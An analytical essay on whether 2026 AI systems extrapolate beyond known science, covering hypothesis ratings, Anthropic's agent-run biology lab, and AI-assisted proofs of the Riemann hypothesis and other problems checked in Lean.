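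In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), scientists rated hypotheses that language models had written about research puzzles from the scientists' own papers. The criteria included novelty (whether a hypothesis introduced new, unseen and interesting ideas), feasibility (whether researchers could measure and test it) and probability (how believable it sounded given existing knowledge or its internal logic).

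This last criterion makes it harder to use the ratings to measure extrapolation. A hypothesis that departs from what scientists already believe will tend to sound less probable than one that stays close to it, even if it later turns out to be right. General relativity, for example, might have scored badly in 1911. Ratings can show whether scientists find a model's ideas promising, but not how many of them are true.

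Language models are also unreliable judges of ideas. They rarely reject one, as the title of the 2026 study indicates. In one version of the prompts, the researchers told models to give the lowest score, 1 out of 9, to any hypothesis that was clearly poor in some respect. In physics and astronomy, human reviewers rated one-page project plans by humans and by models from mid-2025 about equally, but two newer models scored the AI-written plans about one point higher. Experts had supplied the ideas for those projects, so the comparison concerns planning rather than invention. Still, a model that approves too many ideas can't do the filtering that Sutton considers essential to discovery.

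Laboratory experiments can do that filtering. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had set up a molecular biology laboratory where Claude agents read the literature and propose hypotheses, and human scientists test them. *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (MIT Technology Review, 2026) describes a system of 950 agents that worked for 21 hours and found a pattern of repeated DNA around a known enzyme. If all the agents ran the whole time, that equals more than two years of work by a single agent.

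Anthropic says nobody had described this particular pattern before, and compares it to the one that led to CRISPR, the gene-editing technology. Some biologists objected that the announcement exaggerated the result, and critics pointed to earlier research. One biologist wrote in a widely shared post that finding strange genes clustered with repeated sequences is often the easy part. The head of the drug company Eli Lilly agreed.

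The agents found a new example of a pattern that biologists already knew to look for, so the finding is probably a short step beyond published knowledge. Such a search can still be valuable, because databases hold millions of DNA sequences, more than people can examine. To develop something like gene editing from the pattern, scientists would have to find out what the enzyme and the repeats do, and then learn to control them.

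## What the mathematical proofs of 2026 show

Mathematicians can test a proposed proof without a laboratory, because a computer can check every step. Early in 2026, Scientific American still described AI as nowhere near able to solve major open problems in mathematics. By December, language models had settled several of the most famous ones, with human help ranging from very little to a lot.

### Four results

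In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room it takes to turn a needle around, and human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025. OpenAI announced the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

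In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It states that all the inputs at which this function equals zero, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. As Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, this sets the tightest possible limit on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. For example, there are 78,498 primes below one million, and the standard estimate is about 78,628. The hypothesis guarantees that, as one counts higher, this error grows at most slightly faster than the square root of the number reached.

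Also in November, OpenAI published a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers by the school method takes about n³ steps, so doubling n makes the work eight times as large. With the best earlier method, which had an exponent of about 2.37, doubling n makes the work 5.2 times as large. The new method, with an exponent of 2.25, reduces this to 4.8 times. The proof also shows that no method can do better for very large tables. Many researchers had expected an exponent of 2, as Maier notes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026).

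Some operations move the points of a space but keep a smaller part of the space within itself. Turning a globe, for example, keeps every point on its axis on the axis. The invariant subspace problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space keeps such a part. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper by Claude that constructs an operator with no such part, so the answer is no. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that a formal version of the proof passed computer proof checkers.

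These four are among many recent proofs. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

### Guidance, prompts and failed attempts

The Riemann proof took months of work by an expert. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine article that contrasts Alpöge's repeated guidance of Claude with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof therefore shows what an expert and a model can do together, but it is hard to say how much of the direction came from each.

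Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, without an ordinary paper. The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof after four checks. They confirmed that the formal statement of the hypothesis is correct, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement, and that several independent programs accept the logic. Two of those programs have been formally proved never to accept an invalid proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check, which found that the result depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

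OpenAI's October release is better evidence of what a model can do with little guidance. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to a model and published 372 results. Of these, 63% solved the problem completely and 27% solved special cases. About 42% came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs within days and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

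The success rate was therefore about 9%, or 6% if only complete solutions count. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If each failed attempt cost about as much, OpenAI spent $1,000 to $11,000 for every result it published.

OpenAI disclosed how many problems it had tried, but many announcements leave this out. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, cite a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, who complained that "successes are announced and failures are not". They chose 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026, and gave five AI models $300 of computing per problem to prove or disprove each one in Lean, without human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four models solved none.

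Models thus look much less impressive in a test with a fixed list of problems and a fixed budget than in a series of announcements. Adamczewski and Bloom measured how reliably a model solves hard problems within a small budget, and a 3% success rate is too low to rely on. But a single correct proof of a famous conjecture is enough to show that a model could produce one. djbinder's list also reduces the bias from selective reporting, because it ranks problems by how much mathematicians discuss them, whether or not an AI has solved them.

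### Are the models just good at counterexamples?

Models may have solved these problems without extrapolating much, because they are good at finding counterexamples. One counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim, and a model can try a great many candidates. Gowers observed in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (August 2026) that nearly all the most famous problems AI had solved by then were settled by counterexamples. These included the Jacobian conjecture, about when certain formulas can be reversed, and the unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

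This pattern did not last. djbinder found that, among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. They also made up about a fifth of the results in OpenAI's October release. The models helped prove both the Riemann hypothesis and local smoothing. The matrix result needed a new method and a proof that no other method is faster, which nobody can establish by trying methods one at a time.

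The exact shares depend on what counts as a counterexample, which Gowers shows is less obvious than it seems. Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes. Logically, this is a counterexample to the claim that there are always larger odd numbers that aren't such sums. Mathematicians wouldn't describe it that way, because the hard part is proving something about all large numbers, not finding one special number. But the gap between a fifth and a quarter is small, and reclassifying some of the results wouldn't restore the August pattern.

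### The case for calling it extrapolation

The main argument that these proofs show extrapolation is that they were not in any training data. A model can't have memorized a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody had written one. This makes the proofs much clearer evidence of extrapolation than a high score on an old benchmark.

The point holds less well where mathematicians were already close to an answer. *anaguma's Shortform*, a page of short posts on the forum LessWrong, describes a dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern the flow of fluids. OpenAI researchers told the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster that an internal model had proved that solutions can break down in finite time when a smooth force acts on the fluid. Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on this problem for a year and put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether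 the model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. If it had, the model might have needed to supply only the last steps, because private drafts can contain parts of an answer that are missing from the published literature.

Some of the results also contradicted what experts believed. If a model only continued the most likely text, it should have favored an exponent of 2 for matrix multiplication. The counterexample to the unit distance conjecture is a similar case. Logic Matters' *On the mathematical abilities of LLMs* includes a reader's comment that people may have missed it because they thought the conjecture was true. This shows that the model was not bound by the majority opinion in its training data, but it also suggests that the counterexample may have been easier to find than the conjecture's fame implied, since few people were looking for one.

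Mathematicians tried and failed for decades to solve these problems, even though they had access to the same literature as the models, so the proofs can't have been obvious from it. I think this is a good argument that the problems were hard for people, but a weaker one that the answers were far from the training data, because the proofs may combine known techniques from fields that no single person had mastered.

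### The case against

A proof can be hard to find even though every theorem follows from known axioms. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and there are 50 reasonable choices at each. There are then about 10^1699 possible sequences, and almost none of them reach the theorem. A skeptic could object that the model only brought out what was already in the axioms. In one sense this is true of all mathematics, including the work of the greatest human mathematicians, and it doesn't show that the model's proof was close to a known one.

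The axioms provide rules of logic that remain valid however long the proof is and however unfamiliar the objects are. Chemistry has few rules like this, since a small change to a molecule can reverse its effect on an enzyme. Success in mathematics therefore fits the view that models can learn general rules and apply them far from their examples, but it doesn't show whether they will find equally dependable rules in other subjects.

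The more serious objection, from the short-reach view, is that each step in a proof may be familiar and only the order of the steps new. Much of what mathematicians have reported about the proofs supports this objection.

### What a checker adds

Long proofs would be nearly impossible without a way to catch errors. Rubinstein's independent check of the Riemann proof covered 1,484,729 declarations, the separate definitions and statements on which the result depends. Some of them come from Lean's existing library, but even a model that got one declaration in a million wrong would have only a 23% chance of getting that many right.

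A checker also makes proofs easier to find. Suppose a proof needs 20 lemmas (smaller results on the way to the main one) and a model proves each lemma in one attempt out of ten. If it wrote the whole proof at once, it would get every lemma right about once in 10^20 tries. If a checker can confirm each lemma separately, the model needs only about 200 attempts at single lemmas, because it can keep the ones that pass and retry only the ones that fail.

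This calculation assumes that someone has already chosen the right 20 lemmas. Lean can reject a false lemma, but it can't identify a true lemma that won't help prove the theorem. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* summarizes Gowers's account of seven ways to look for a counterexample. Four of them, such as picking an object at random, suit a machine with broad knowledge that can make many attempts. The other three require judging whether an approach is worth continuing. Gowers calls this sense a "nose" and thinks models still have less of it than people do.

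The proofs depended on both search and the quality of the models' guesses. In one AI mathematics project of 2026, all 650 ideas from the first round failed, and the system used most of its 31 million tokens of output to look for a workable route. But Leech and colleagues estimate that the October results took about three hours of ordinary computing each, which rules out the very large teams of agents that OpenAI had used before. All five models in *FrontierMath Erdős* had to write their proofs in Lean, which checks them automatically, and four of the models solved nothing, so a checker can't make up for poor guesses. The stronger models must be guessing well enough to reach a correct argument within a realistic number of attempts.

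Few sciences allow this kind of search, because experiments are slow and can give misleading results by chance. Lean also can't check a proof until someone has written down exactly what is to be proved. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had put that statement into Lean's library before Alpöge's proof. A physicist looking for a new theory of gravity has no such statement to prove. In mathematics, a model can get the evaluation that Sutton considers essential to discovery with little effort.

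### A new result, a new combination or a new concept

People who argue about whether AI has done something new in mathematics often mean different things by "new". A new result is a true statement that nobody had proved before. A new combination of methods uses known techniques together in a way that nobody had before. A new concept is an idea mathematicians can reason with that they did not have before, such as Riemann's insight that the zeros of the zeta function control the distribution of the primes.

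Language models have indisputably proved new results. Kimuya and colleagues could still say that all these proofs lay inside their boundary, but then it is hard to see what that boundary would rule out in mathematics.

The evidence that models can combine known ideas in new ways is also strong. The mathematician Roman Sauer's favorite trick is to replace a manifold (a curved space) with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how moving systems behave in the long run. He writes in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that this trick and two papers that rely on it appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Sauer calls the solutions deeply creative, and the model found uses for his trick that he had not.

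The Riemann proof looks similar on a much larger scale. It builds a big family of functions and sets upper and lower limits on their combined size. The lower limit comes from a more elaborate version of the fact that a nonzero whole number is at least 1 in size. Both limits contain the same enormous term, which cancels, and the remaining terms restrict the error in the count of primes. Alpöge describes an early part of the proof as a descendant of Sergei Stepanov's argument for a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis, and says the full proof contains tens of such lines of argument. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

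These combinations are far more ambitious than those in the training experiments, where small models struggled to apply three or four string functions in a row. They show that a "short reach" from known methods can lead to results that whole fields had failed to find. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan described the unit distance result of May 2026 as a real conceptual advance built from existing ideas. Many human concepts also began as new uses for old tools. If Mullainathan is right, there is no sharp line between combining existing ideas and forming a new concept.

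It is not yet known whether any of the proofs contains a new concept in the stronger sense. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* of "clever new ideas" in OpenAI's 372 papers and expects that mathematicians who understood them could do all sorts of new things. But mathematicians mostly don't understand them yet. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said of the Riemann hypothesis, "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett). Rubinstein's 265-page guide reduces the main inequality in the proof to 13 hypotheses in classical terms, but doesn't prove any of them outright.

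Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37". The Go program AlphaGo played the original Move 37 in a 2016 match, and commentators first took it for a mistake. The comparison is apt, and both sides of the debate about extrapolation can use it. AlphaGo found an idea that strong players had overlooked, but it did so within the fixed rules of a game that people had invented.

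These proofs introduce no new axioms, so Zahavy could likewise class them all as deduction, but I don't think this settles the matter. Finding a proof often requires guessing an intermediate statement that would imply the goal, then trying to prove that statement. This is close to what Zahavy calls abduction, although the goal here was fixed in advance. There is also a small sign that models can find results nobody asked for. Earlier in the year, Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but produced a new result about the zeta function, which Anthropic describes as an unintended by-product.

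The proofs may become easier to judge as they get shorter. Five days after Alpöge's release, Anthropic researchers published a version with 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. If mathematicians can eventually reduce the proof to published theorems applied in a clever order, it will have been a combination of known results. The model will have contributed a new concept if what remains includes a construction found nowhere in the earlier literature, and people start using it to prove other things.
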